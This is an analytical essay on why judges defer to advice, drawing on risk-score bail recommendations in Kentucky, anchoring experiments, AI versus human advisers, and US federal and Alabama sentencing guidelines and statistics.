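A judge may also follow advice because doing so is safer. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame for a bad release with whoever recommended it.

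Albright tested this idea with a change in Kentucky law. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival in jail, and the judge decides in a few minutes whether the person must post money to get out. Since March 2011 the state had used a fixed scoring system from 0 to 24, and officers could tell judges whether a defendant's risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scores did not change.

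In simplified form, Albright's model has a judge require money when

*p* × *b* > *q* × *k*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant, if released without money, will miss court or be arrested again, and *b* is the cost to the judge of the resulting blame. On the other side, *q* is the chance that a defendant who must post money stays in jail, and *k* is the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. Suppose *p* is 20 percent, *b* is 10, *q* is 50 percent and *k* is 3. Release then has an expected cost of 2 and requiring money costs 1.5, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation to release lowers the blame from 10 to 6, the expected cost of release drops to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant. The judge's view of the risk is the same in both cases.

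After the new law, the rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, initially 31 percent, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, across about 131,000 cases. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so the rise suggests that they did not use the recommendations only as information about risk.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between 13 and 14 points, who posed nearly the same risk. After the law took effect, those just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to go free without posting money. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. The recommendation therefore accounts for at most the remaining 6.2 points, an increase of about 40 percent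 over the 16 percent release rate among defendants who scored 14.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80 percent of cases. She based this on the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Allowing for the remaining cases lowers the minimum effect to 4.6 points, which gives the range of 30–40 percent.

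A separate check covered people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could learn little about them from a "low risk" label, yet the share released without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent.

These results are good evidence that the recommendation had an effect beyond the prediction behind it. They are weaker evidence that the reason was blame. Albright supports that reading with examples from elsewhere, such as New York judges who said they released people only "because the law forced them to", and a school therapist who worried about letting someone go after a tool had marked them as high risk. But the study did not measure blame, and several other explanations fit the same numbers:

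- Judges who wanted to require money against the recommendation now had to give a reason. A few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough, but even a small effort can discourage people.
- The recommendation came from the state legislature. Judges may have taken it as a statement of how much risk the public was willing to accept, and changed their decisions out of respect for the law.
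- The same law ran to about 150 pages and changed other parts of the justice system. Albright removed cases affected by new rules on arrests, but had less than three months of data from before the law with which to check for other trends.

A direct test of the blame explanation would vary judges' exposure to criticism while keeping the recommendation the same. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges made harsher decisions after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Such an arrest may draw public scrutiny to lenient judges, which would fit the blame explanation, but it may also simply make judges more worried about crime.

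Kentucky also shows that advice can have a large influence without deciding most cases. Even with the recommendation in place, judges required money from roughly half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants.

### What a single score leaves out

When sentencing, a judge is supposed to punish in proportion to the wrong, discourage the defendant and others from offending, protect the public, and help the defendant return to society. A risk score bears mainly on protecting the public. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, argues that a precise, official-looking score can lead a judge to give that aim too much weight, an effect he calls "philosophy anchoring". He considers it more dangerous than ordinary anchoring on a starting number.

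A 19-year-old who commits a minor theft may receive a high risk score because young people reoffend more often. His age may also make him less to blame and easier to rehabilitate, but the score measures only the risk of reoffending. A judge who begins by asking whether he is dangerous may never give proper attention to blame and rehabilitation. The advice could therefore shape the decision even if the judge did not anchor on a particular sentence length.

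This kind of influence is hard to detect. The score can be accurate, so a judge who checks it will find no error. The judge's final sentence may also differ from anything the tool's makers would have recommended, in which case the adherence rate doesn't measure the influence.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Donohue cites an experiment by the legal scholar Sonja Starr as suggesting that risk figures might change how much weight people give to different aims of sentencing. But judges considered danger before they had scores, and a score might only replace a rough guess with a better one. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare how judges weigh all the aims with and without a score. The worry also applies less to bail, where the main legal concerns are court appearance and public safety, which pretrial scores measure.

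### Lack of time

Busy reviewers seem likely to accept more advice, because checking a recommendation takes effort and accepting it takes almost none. Collins notes a theory that anchoring is a sensible way to save effort. In this theory, people adjust away from a starting number until the likely benefit of further thought no longer justifies the effort, so someone with less time will stop closer to the number.

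The direct evidence is weak. In their first experiment on exam results, Rastogi and colleagues gave workers 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction. Those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the AI's wrong answers. Collins points out that the result was barely statistically significant and that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. In the researchers' second experiment, which tried several ways of allotting time, every change that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Extra time may simply have made people more willing to disagree.

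None of these studies varied a judge's caseload. Kentucky's bail calls lasted only minutes, but they were just as short before judges began receiving recommendations, so haste alone cannot explain the change. Haste also doesn't easily explain why judges released more people with no risk factors, since those cases were simple enough to assess in a short call. Lack of time may well increase deference in longer, more complicated cases, where a proper check could take hours, but researchers have not yet shown this in court.

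### Human and machine advisers

None of these causes requires the adviser to be a machine. People might still defer more to software because it seems objective, or less because it seems to lack human understanding. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested this with two online experiments in Japan, where lay judges decide sentences together with professional judges. The experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants, of whom they analyzed 787 and 860 after removing everyone who wrongly answered a question about the facts of the case.

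Each participant read about a killing and received two opposing recommendations. For half of them, a human judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were swapped. The researchers also varied how sympathetic the defendant was. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled either a husband who regularly beat her or a chronically ill husband she was tired of. In the second, a man had killed either his terminally ill mother, who wanted to die, or a mother who was pressing him to move out. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

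Which adviser had recommended prison made no detectable difference in either experiment, although the researchers had expected people to side with the human judge in the sympathetic cases. The facts mattered a great deal, with average answers of 3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 for the other wife, and 3.6 and 6.0 for the two sons.

Watamura and colleagues interpret this result as equal deference to the judge and the AI. But each participant saw one recommendation for prison and one against, so equal deference to both would cancel out and produce the same result as no deference at all. The experiments also had no group that decided without advice. They give no reason to expect people to follow an AI more readily than a human judge, but they don't show how far people follow either one.

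Other studies have found a preference for human advice. Watamura and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which people deciding a sentence for robbery and homicide deferred to both human experts and an AI. Participants deferred more to the humans in the more serious decisions when they wanted a heavier sentence.

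## Rules that make departing from the federal guidelines costly

Federal judges, unlike Maryland judges, take on extra work and some legal risk when they sentence outside the recommended range. Both can influence even a judge who isn't swayed by the number itself and doesn't fear blame.

### A federal sentencing step by step

Suppose the judge in the bank robbery case thinks 60 months is enough, though the guideline range is 78–97 months. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court set out the steps she must follow, in order.

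The judge first calculates the guidelines range, even if she doubts that she will use it. A mistake in the calculation is a procedural error, and an appeals court can overturn the sentence for it whether the sentence is inside or outside the range. The calculation takes the same work whether or not she follows the range, but it means she sees 78–97 months before she chooses a sentence.

Both sides then argue for the sentence they want. The prosecutor may well oppose a judge who wants to go below the range. Baron-Evans and Stith (2012) recount in *Booker Rules* that in January 2005, about two weeks after the guidelines became advisory, the Department of Justice told prosecutors to seek sentences within the range in all but extraordinary cases.

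Next she weighs the factors in the sentencing statute, which include the circumstances of the crime, the defendant's history and the aims of sentencing. She may not presume that the range is reasonable, so in principle she starts with no preference between 60 months and 78 months. But the statute also requires her to consider the range itself and the need to avoid unwarranted differences in the sentences of similar defendants, and she can satisfy both requirements most easily with a sentence inside the range.

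She must then explain her choice. A brief explanation can be enough if she stays in the range, but if she leaves it, her reasons must be strong enough to justify how far she departs. A 30-month sentence therefore needs more support than a 60-month one. She must also put specific reasons on the form that goes to the Sentencing Commission. The trial judge in *Gall* made a lengthy statement in court, filed a detailed memorandum and added written reasons to the judgment.

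Finally, either side may appeal. The appeals court applies the same deferential test to every sentence and cannot reverse one merely because it would have chosen another. However, it may presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable. It may not presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, though it may consider how far outside it is. The judge's 60-month sentence will probably survive an appeal if she has explained it well, but a 78-month sentence would probably survive with less explanation.

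### How the ranges became advisory

The pressure on judges to sentence within the guideline range is partly deliberate. In the case that became *United States v. Booker* (2005), a jury convicted a man of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine. With his record, that meant a range of 210–262 months. The judge then found that he had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to 360 months to life. The guidelines were still binding, and the judge imposed 360 months. The Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because the longer sentence depended on facts that no jury had found. It added that advisory guidelines would not have raised the problem.

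A different majority of the justices chose the remedy, striking out the provision that made the guidelines binding and another that told appeals courts to review departures from them afresh. Judges still had to "consult" the guidelines, appeals courts would check sentences for reasonableness, and the Commission would continue collecting data and revising its ranges. Justice Breyer, who wrote the opinion, expected these features to keep moving sentences toward the uniformity that Congress wanted.

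*"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker* (Bissonnette, 2006) points out that the Booker opinion did not explain what consulting the guidelines meant. A month after the ruling, *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* (Rosenzweig, 2005) described some judges who promised to give the guideline range "heavy weight" and others who treated it as one factor among many. The Sentencing Commission trained judges to give the range substantial weight. According to Baron-Evans and Stith, who favor the advisory system, many lower courts kept treating the guidelines as "virtually mandatory".

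The Supreme Court next considered the rules for appeals. A defendant named Rita faced a guideline range of 33–41 months and asked for less because of his health, his military experience and the danger he might face in prison. The judge gave him 33 months. The questions presented in *Rita v. United States* (2006) included whether appellate review had preserved "de facto mandatory Guidelines". In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Court allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court reasoned that the Commission and the judge are trying to do the same thing, so a sentence they agree on is probably sound.

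This argument would be stronger if the judge and the Commission reached their judgments independently. But the judge has to start from the Commission's number, and the anchoring experiments suggest that starting from a number pulls later judgments toward it. The advice may therefore have caused some of the agreement that the Court took as a sign of a reasonable sentence.

The presumption applies only on appeal, and the sentencing judge may not rely on it, as the defense lawyers' association NACDL stressed. Lawyers disagreed about how much the presumption would matter. A commentary from the training company Lorman (2007) suggested that judges might sentence within the guideline range more often to avoid reversal. In *What Is Lovely and Not So Lovely About Rita*, the defense lawyers Baron-Evans and Kaplan (2007) argued in effect that the presumption had no independent legal force.

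*Gall*, decided six months after *Rita*, made it safer for judges to sentence outside the guideline range. Brian Gall had joined a group selling ecstasy while in college and quit after seven months. By the time he was sentenced, he had graduated and started a construction business. His range was 30–37 months, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeals court reversed, calling this a "100% downward variance" that required extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and the use of percentages. It pointed out that probation is always 100 percent below the range, whether the range is one month or 100 years. It kept the milder rule that a larger difference needs a stronger justification. On the same day, in *Kimbrough v. United States*, the Court allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagree with its policy.

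### When advice counts as law

Rosenzweig argued in 2005 that this compromise could not last. If the guidelines had no practical effect, he reasoned, sentences would again vary from judge to judge. If they had enough effect to prevent that, they would amount to a legal constraint, and the jury-trial problem would return. He predicted that *Booker* would no longer be controlling law within five years. The decision has lasted more than 20 years, but the Court has since given conflicting signals about how much force an advisory range has.

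*Peugh v. United States* (2013) concerned a man who committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when the guidelines recommended 30–37 months. By the time he was sentenced, the Commission had raised the range to 70–87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The Court held, five to four, that using the higher range violated the Constitution's ban on retroactive increases in punishment. The government had argued that an advisory range could not violate the ban because the judge was free to ignore it. The majority replied that the higher range created a significant risk of a longer sentence, because judges must start from the range and justify leaving it. It also cited evidence that sentences rise and fall with the range.

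*Molina-Martinez v. United States* (2016) involved a mistake much like those on Maryland's worksheets. A probation officer miscounted the defendant's past convictions and reported a range of 77–96 months when the correct one was 70–87. Nobody noticed, and the judge imposed 77 months, the bottom of the wrong range. The appeals court upheld the sentence because 77 also fell within the correct range and the defendant had no further proof that the mistake had affected it. The Supreme Court held that in most cases the wrong range is enough by itself to show a reasonable probability that the sentence would have been different. The Court was in effect assuming that ranges influence sentences, which the Maryland estimates mostly support.

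In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that defendants cannot challenge the advisory guidelines for vagueness. A judge had sentenced Travis Beckles to 360 months under a guideline for career offenders, which covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court had struck down the same wording in a statute in 2015 as unconstitutionally vague, but it reasoned that the guidelines do not fix the permissible sentences and only guide the judge's choice within statutory limits.

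The majority in *Beckles* reconciled the decision with *Peugh* by arguing that the two constitutional rules serve different purposes. The ban on retroactive punishment protects people from the risk of a longer sentence. The vagueness rule protects them from unclear laws and arbitrary enforcement, and the statute had already made the possible punishment clear. This distinction is legally coherent but fits poorly with how judges use the ranges. If a higher range creates a significant risk of a longer sentence, a vague guideline creates the same risk whenever one judge reads it to produce the higher range and another does not. Justice Sotomayor, who wrote *Peugh*, agreed that Beckles should lose but rejected the majority's broad rule, partly because the guidelines anchor federal sentences.

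*Peugh* is a better guide than *Beckles* to whether advice binds in practice, because the Court based its decision in *Peugh* on how judges respond to a sentencing range, and its decision in *Beckles* on what a range can legally compel.

### The end of the separate departure step

Until recently, a judge could leave the guideline range through a departure, which relied on one of the guidelines' own exceptions, as well as through a variance. Departures took more work because the judge had to find an exception that fit the case, and a procedural rule sometimes required advance notice to the parties. The Supreme Court ruled in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) that this notice rule did not apply to variances. In fiscal year 2024, judges used variances in 32 percent of cases and departures in only 4 percent, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*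 (2025).

On November 1, 2025, an amendment removed the guidelines' provisions for departures. Judges now go straight from calculating the guideline range to weighing the statutory factors. The old grounds for departure remain in an appendix, and judges may still rely on the same facts to justify a variance. The Commission expects the change to be "outcome neutral", which seems likely because judges had already mostly stopped using departures.

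Judges' earlier move to variances suggests that procedural burdens matter. When a departure and a variance would lead to the same sentence, judges increasingly chose the variance, which required fewer formalities. But variances also let them rely on a wider range of reasons, so the notice rule may explain only part of the shift.

### Forms and published data

Another argument is that forms and data collection kept judges in the habit of using the guidelines after 2005. In 2003 Congress tightened the rules on written reasons for sentences below the range and gave the Attorney General access to data that identified individual judges. *Booker* left the Commission's data collection in place. A judge who chose 60 months by considering the robber's life must still record the sentence on the Commission's form as a deviation from the range of 78–97 months and give reasons from a set of categories.

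Outsiders can also use sentencing records to compare judges. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research center at Syracuse University, publishes named judges' average sentences alongside their districts' averages. In an email discussion soon after *Booker*, many federal judges favored continuing to sentence within the guidelines to avoid a harsh reaction from Congress.

The emails are good evidence that outside scrutiny mattered to some judges. The effect of the forms is harder to establish because federal judges everywhere used them, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. Judges could also follow the guidelines out of habit or sincere agreement. In a 2010 survey cited by Baron-Evans and Stith, 75 percent of district judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, while 3 percent preferred the old mandatory one. Records of disagreement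 can also weaken a guideline, since the Commission may revise a range that judges often reject.

### Alabama's change from voluntary to presumptive guidelines

Alabama offers a clearer test, because the state changed the legal force of its recommendations for some crimes and not for others. In October 2006 it introduced its first guidelines, which were worksheets that recommended sentences for many common felonies. Judges had to state on the record that they had considered the worksheet, but they could choose another sentence without penalty, and a defendant or prosecutor generally could not appeal on that ground. In October 2013 the guidelines became presumptive for many nonviolent drug and property crimes, so a judge needed an aggravating or mitigating circumstance to leave the recommended range.

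Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, analyzed 221,934 sentences by 355 Alabama judges between 2002 and 2015. Colquitt chaired the state's sentencing commission, which supplied the data. The average total sentences, in months, were:

| Type of crime | Before October 2006 | October 2006 to October 2013 | After October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
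| Nonviolent drug and property | 84.6 (no guidelines) | 80.0 (voluntary) | 58.7 (presumptive) |
| Violent crimes and burglary | 149.9 (no guidelines) | 141.9 (voluntary) | 139.9 (voluntary) |
| Crimes without a worksheet | 112.0 | 114.3 | 109.6 |

The researchers compared the change for crimes with a worksheet to the change for crimes without one. This removes trends that affected all sentences, such as a general move toward leniency. They also adjusted for the judge, the county, the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's record. They estimated that voluntary guidelines shortened sentences by about seven months and presumptive guidelines by about 24 months.

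The second estimate appears to cover the whole change since the period without guidelines. After the voluntary period, the average sentence for drug and property crimes fell by 21 months, while the average for crimes without a worksheet fell by 5. By this rough calculation, making the guidelines presumptive shortened sentences by a further 16 or 17 months, still more than twice the effect of the voluntary guidelines.

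Edwards and colleagues sorted the judges into four equal groups by how harshly they had sentenced similar defendants before 2006. The voluntary guidelines led the two middle groups to shorten their sentences but had no statistically detectable effect on the harshest or the most lenient judges. The presumptive guidelines affected all four groups, and the harshest judges most. The gap between the harshest and most lenient groups narrowed by about ten months when the guidelines became presumptive, but the researchers found no such narrowing under the voluntary guidelines.

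Two checks support the link to the 2013 reform. The researchers pretended that the reform had happened in other years and found little sign of an effect. They also looked for an effect in 2013 on violent crimes and burglary, whose guidelines stayed voluntary, and found about as many statistically significant results as chance would produce.

The size of the effect is less certain. In 2013 the legislature also told the sentencing commission to modify the guidelines as needed, so part of the drop could reflect different recommendations. Prosecutors may have changed their plea offers, although the researchers found no sign that they had switched to charges outside the new rules. The figures also include time that defendants might never serve. An Alabama judge can announce a four-year sentence but order only two years in custody, suspending the rest unless the defendant violates probation. The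 average custody ordered for drug and property crimes fell much less after 2013 than the average full sentence did, from 28 months to 23. For crimes without a worksheet, it fell from 45 months to 43.

The law professor John Pfaff found a similar ranking in an earlier comparison of states, which Edwards and colleagues summarize. Voluntary guidelines reduced the variation in sentences by up to 35 percent for violent crimes and 21 percent for property crimes, while binding guidelines reduced it by about 57 and 54 percent.

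Since 2005, the federal system has fallen between Alabama's two arrangements in how tightly it constrains judges. A federal judge can leave the range without citing a listed circumstance, but must justify the sentence, and an appeals court may review it. If federal judges resemble Alabama's, these milder constraints will most affect the judges whose own views are furthest from the range, because a recommendation alone is least likely to move them.

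## What federal judges did once the guidelines were advisory

Federal judges began leaving the guideline range more often as soon as it became advisory in 2005, and the shift continued for years. They sentenced within the range in roughly seven in ten cases in fiscal year 2004 and in a little over six in ten by 2006. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* covers the past ten years.

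| Fiscal year | Within range | Variance | Reduced for cooperation | Reduced for an early plea | Other reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 48.6 | 25.5 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| 2017 | 49.1 | 26.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| 2018 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 51.4 | 25.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 2020 | 50.4 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| 2021 | 42.8 | 31.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 41.9 | 32.2 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
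| 2023 | 42.4 | 33.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 45.7 | 33.0 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 51.5 | 31.2 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 2.7 |

The last three columns are departures. Cooperation means helping prosecutors with another case. Early-plea reductions reward a quick guilty plea. Their pre-2025 figures are what remains after subtracting the other categories. Upward departures, which never exceeded 0.7 percent, make up the rest.

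Since fiscal year 2018, the U.S. Sentencing Commission has classified each case by the guideline the judge applied, and it has moved the production of child pornography into the sexual abuse category. The Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* explains that some comparisons with earlier years are therefore unreliable. These changes affect figures on particular crimes more than the overall share of sentences within the guideline range. Figures for later years will be even harder to compare with earlier ones, because 2025 was the last full fiscal year in which judges could use departures.

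The figures from before 2005 also overstate how closely courts followed the guidelines. *Booker Circumvention?* (Lynch 2019) describes research on plea bargaining by Stephen Schulhofer and Ilene Nagel, who found that courts circumvented the guidelines in 20–35 percent of the cases they studied while the guidelines were binding, often because prosecutors used plea terms to control the offense level. A sentence within the resulting, artificially low range would look like compliance. Some of the later fall in compliance may therefore be previously hidden disagreement becoming visible.

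### Who asked for the lower sentence

In 2025 the government requested, proposed or agreed to more than half of the sentences below the guideline range, so a lower sentence isn't always the judge's idea.

| Sentence in fiscal year 2025 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below the range, with the government's support | 16,636 | 25.2% |
| Below the range, without it | 12,282 | 18.6% |
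| Above the range | 3,139 | 4.8% |

Excluding cases with government-supported reductions leaves 49,400 cases. Judges stayed within the guideline range in 69 percent of these, compared with the headline figure of 51.5 percent. They went below the range in 25 percent and above it in 6 percent.

But 18.6 percent is also only an approximate count of judges' own overrides. A judge who accepts a prosecutor's request for a lower sentence might have gone below the range anyway. In about a fifth of the downward variances that the government did not request, the defense asked for a lower sentence and the government did not object. The clearest evidence in the data of judges using their freedom comes from about half of these variances, or 8 percent of all federal cases, in which the judge sided with the defense over the government's objection.

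### Whether the recent rise means renewed deference

The share within the range rose by 9.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Judges may have become more deferential, but the mix of cases may also have changed. In 2025 immigration offenses made up 24,927 of the 66,036 cases. Judges sentenced within the range in 69.8 percent of them, compared with 40.3 percent of all other cases (16,572 of 41,109). If both rates stayed fixed, the overall percentage would depend only on the caseload:

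share within the range = 40.3 + 29.5 × *m*

where *m* is the fraction of cases that involve immigration. It was 0.38 in 2025. To produce the 42.4 percent of 2023, it would have to have been only 0.07. That is implausible, since Lynch wrote in 2019 that immigration cases had been closing the gap with drug trafficking cases since 2009. Suppose instead that immigration made up 30 percent of cases in 2023. Its growth to 38 percent would then explain about 2 of the 9 points.

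Most of the rise came from a fall in reductions that judges grant at the prosecution's request. Early-plea reductions fell by 3.9 points and cooperation reductions by 2.0. Variances, where judges have the most freedom, fell by 1.9 points and remained well above their level before 2021.

The caseload could again explain part of the fall in cooperation reductions, because immigration cases increased and fewer than 1 percent of immigration defendants received one in 2025. Early-plea reductions are harder to explain this way. Four-fifths of them went to immigration defendants, so they should have become more common as immigration cases increased. Either prosecutors offered them less often, or the new cases arrived in districts that rarely use them. Neither explanation would mean judges had become more deferential. To test whether they had, researchers would need to compare judges' unrequested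 reductions year by year within each type of crime.

The same caution applies to 2021, when variances suddenly rose by almost 5 points. No Supreme Court decision changed the guidelines' legal force that year. In 2025 judges used variances in only 14 percent of immigration cases but 41 percent of other cases, so a fall in immigration cases during the pandemic would by itself have raised the overall variance rate and made judges look more independent.

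### Differences between districts

In 2025 judges in Northern California sentenced within the guideline range in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 76.4 percent in Western Texas. The Northern Mariana Islands had a slightly higher rate than Western Texas, but only 17 cases. The busiest border courts, Western and Southern Texas, handled 27 percent of the country's cases and have a large effect on the national average. Without them, the national share within the range would have been 43.4 percent.

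The mix of crimes each district handles cannot explain the whole spread. At national rates, a district with only immigration cases would be at about 70 percent, and one with none would be at about 40 percent. Northern California is below 22.6 percent, the national rate for bribery and corruption, which is the lowest for any type of crime. No mix of crimes could produce a rate that low at national rates, so something about that court, its prosecutors or its particular cases must also matter.

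Appeals courts don't fully explain the variation between districts either. The same appeals court reviews sentences from Northern and Southern Georgia, but judges sentenced within the range in 35.1 percent of cases in Northern Georgia and 75.0 percent in Southern Georgia. The difference came mostly from variances, which judges used in 55.8 percent of cases in the north and 11.4 percent in the south.

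A low share of sentences within the guideline range can also result from prosecutors' decisions. In Southern California, only 27.4 percent of sentences fell within the range, but 48.1 percent of defendants received an early-plea reduction. In Western Texas, only 12 of more than 10,000 defendants did. Judges in Southern California used variances in 10.3 percent of cases, about half as often as judges in Western Texas. Much of the gap between the two courts' within-range rates comes from the prosecution's early-plea program, so the gap is not good evidence that Southern California's judges were much more independent.

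### How local courts adapted

To learn how courts had responded to the guidelines becoming advisory, Lynch visited four federal districts between 2012 and 2014 and interviewed 75 people. Thirty-seven of them had worked in the system since before the change. She gave the districts invented names to protect her interviewees.

In the district Lynch called Northeast, judges were slow to use their new freedom. A defense lawyer recalled that even liberal judges feared too much leniency would bring back binding guidelines. Prosecutors kept threatening to appeal sentences below the range until the Supreme Court's *Gall* decision in 2007 strengthened the judges' position. In the district she called Rural, judges used their freedom at once and then pulled back. One judge there gave home detention to a defendant whose range started at 36 months, and "looked green" when a colleague congratulated the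 defense lawyer. By the time of Lynch's visits, judges in both districts treated the guidelines as truly advisory.

Southwest, a district on the Mexican border, had one of the country's largest caseloads. Lawyers and judges there relied on standard plea offers, many of which subtracted a fixed number of offense levels in return for a quick plea. Some courtrooms had a laminated sentencing table taped to a computer monitor, and others displayed it as a poster. One lawyer described the judges as "still married to the guidelines". After Lynch accounted for offense level and criminal history, this district had the shortest average sentences of the four. Its courts used the guidelines to organize their work but routinely gave shorter sentences than the guidelines recommended.

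Of the four districts, Southeast changed the least. Its prosecutors had a policy of asking for sentences within the guideline range, and judges in two of its divisions usually agreed. Its average sentence was about 31 months longer than Southwest's. But lawyers in its northernmost division saw more sentences below the range. Defense lawyers in all four districts valued the greater opportunity to present their clients as individuals.

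Lynch found most of her interviewees through public defenders' offices, and they were describing events up to nine years old. Defense lawyers may overestimate how attached judges are to harsh guidelines. Still, the interviews offer explanations for behavior that the national statistics would only count as adherence. Judges in Southwest kept using the range because it helped them get through a heavy caseload, while judges in Northeast at first stayed near it to protect their new discretion.

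Lynch's account also helps reconcile two descriptions of how fast sentencing changed. *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, a collection of excerpts from sentencing research, quotes Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi's finding that departure rates "immediately and dramatically spiked" after the 2005 ruling. Lynch cites Ryan Scott's study of Massachusetts, which found that differences between judges increased slowly and steadily. The national figures dropped about ten points by 2006 and declined further over the next decade, which fits both descriptions.

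### Differences between judges in the same court

If judges had kept deferring to the guidelines, a defendant's sentence should have depended little on which judge heard the case. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, tested this using the random assignment of cases, which gives each judge in a courthouse a similar mix of defendants over time. If one judge's average sentence is consistently longer than a colleague's, the difference probably comes from the judges.

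Yang found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. The published version, Yang (2014), uses records of almost 400,000 defendants that identify the sentencing judge, which the Commission's public data do not. This doubling is better evidence that judges changed their behavior than the national adherence rate is, because a surge in immigration cases could change the national rate but would affect all the judges in a courthouse alike.

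The doubling shows that judges' own views came to matter more, but the guideline range may still have influenced them. If two judges would give sentences of 40 and 100 months without any advice, binding guidelines might bring them to 78 and 82, and advisory ones to 76 and 84. The gap would double from 4 months to 8, but would still be far smaller than the 60-month gap without advice.

According to the excerpts in *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, Jeffery Ulmer and colleagues found that variation between districts did not increase significantly after the 2005 ruling. Their result is compatible with Yang's, because sentences can differ more among judges within one courthouse while the average sentences of different courthouses stay about as far apart as before.

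### Average sentences and the pull of the range

The federal judge Mark Bennett argued that the change to advisory guidelines had "little to no impact on the average length of federal sentences" (quoted in *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*). In *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases in Federal Sentencing* (Bennett, 2014), he attributed this surprisingly small effect mainly to anchoring.

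Bennett drew on experiments with American judges as well as the German dice studies. In one, researchers asked 113 bankruptcy judges to set the interest rate on a restructured loan. All of them read that the original rate was legally irrelevant, but only some learned that it was 21 percent. Those judges set an average rate of 7.13 percent, compared with 6.33 percent for the others.

The average sentence can stay nearly steady even as the share of sentences within the range falls. Suppose 100 defendants each have a recommended sentence of 80 months, and judges at first impose it every time. Later they give half the defendants 70 months instead. The adherence rate falls from 100 to 50 percent, but the average sentence falls by only 5 months. Anchoring would produce this pattern if judges felt free to leave the range but stayed close to it.

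Causes other than anchoring could also have kept the national average sentence fairly steady. Researchers whom Lynch cites found that prosecutors made greater use of mandatory minimum sentences after 2005, and judges usually cannot go below those, even if the guideline range has little influence on them. Average sentences also depend on which crimes prosecutors bring to federal court and how serious they are. Sentences were not entirely steady, either. In Lynch's four districts, adjusted averages moved up and down within a band of 12.5 months between 1992 and 2012, apparently in response to changes in the law. The national average is therefore weak evidence for anchoring, even though the experiments make anchoring likely.

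The Commission concluded in December 2020 that the guidelines "generally continue to have a substantial influence on sentences" (quoted in *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases*, Yaeger, 2021). But average sentences that follow the guidelines could also reflect judges' agreement with them, as Maryland's worksheets partly did.

Sentences at the bottom of the range better show its influence on judges. Merchant (2025), in *A World Without Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, cites a Commission study of sentences from 2005 to 2017. When judges stayed within the range, they chose its lowest point 58.4 percent of the time. When they left it, they were nearly 21 times as likely to go below it as above. For the bank robber with a range of 78–97 months, the most common choice within the range would be exactly 78. This pattern suggests that many judges wanted to give less but stopped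 at the boundary, because judges who chose freely and happened to agree with the guidelines would have no obvious reason to pick the minimum so often. Plea bargains in which prosecutors agree to recommend the minimum probably also account for some of these sentences.

### Habits from the years of binding guidelines

Nancy Gertner, then a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, put more weight on habit. She argued in 2009 that most judges had never learned how to choose a sentence. Before 1987 they had almost no training in it and no body of written decisions to consult, and afterward they were trained only in the guidelines. Many judges appointed later had no other standard for judging a range. Even judges who had opposed the guidelines came to enforce them more rigidly than the law required. She expected many to keep doing so, and thought this a greater danger than judges misusing their new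 freedom.

Gertner also mentioned anchoring, but habit and anchoring lead to different predictions. A habit should weaken as judges gain experience with advisory guidelines and as new judges replace old ones. Anchoring should affect any judge who sees the guideline range before choosing a sentence, including one appointed last year.

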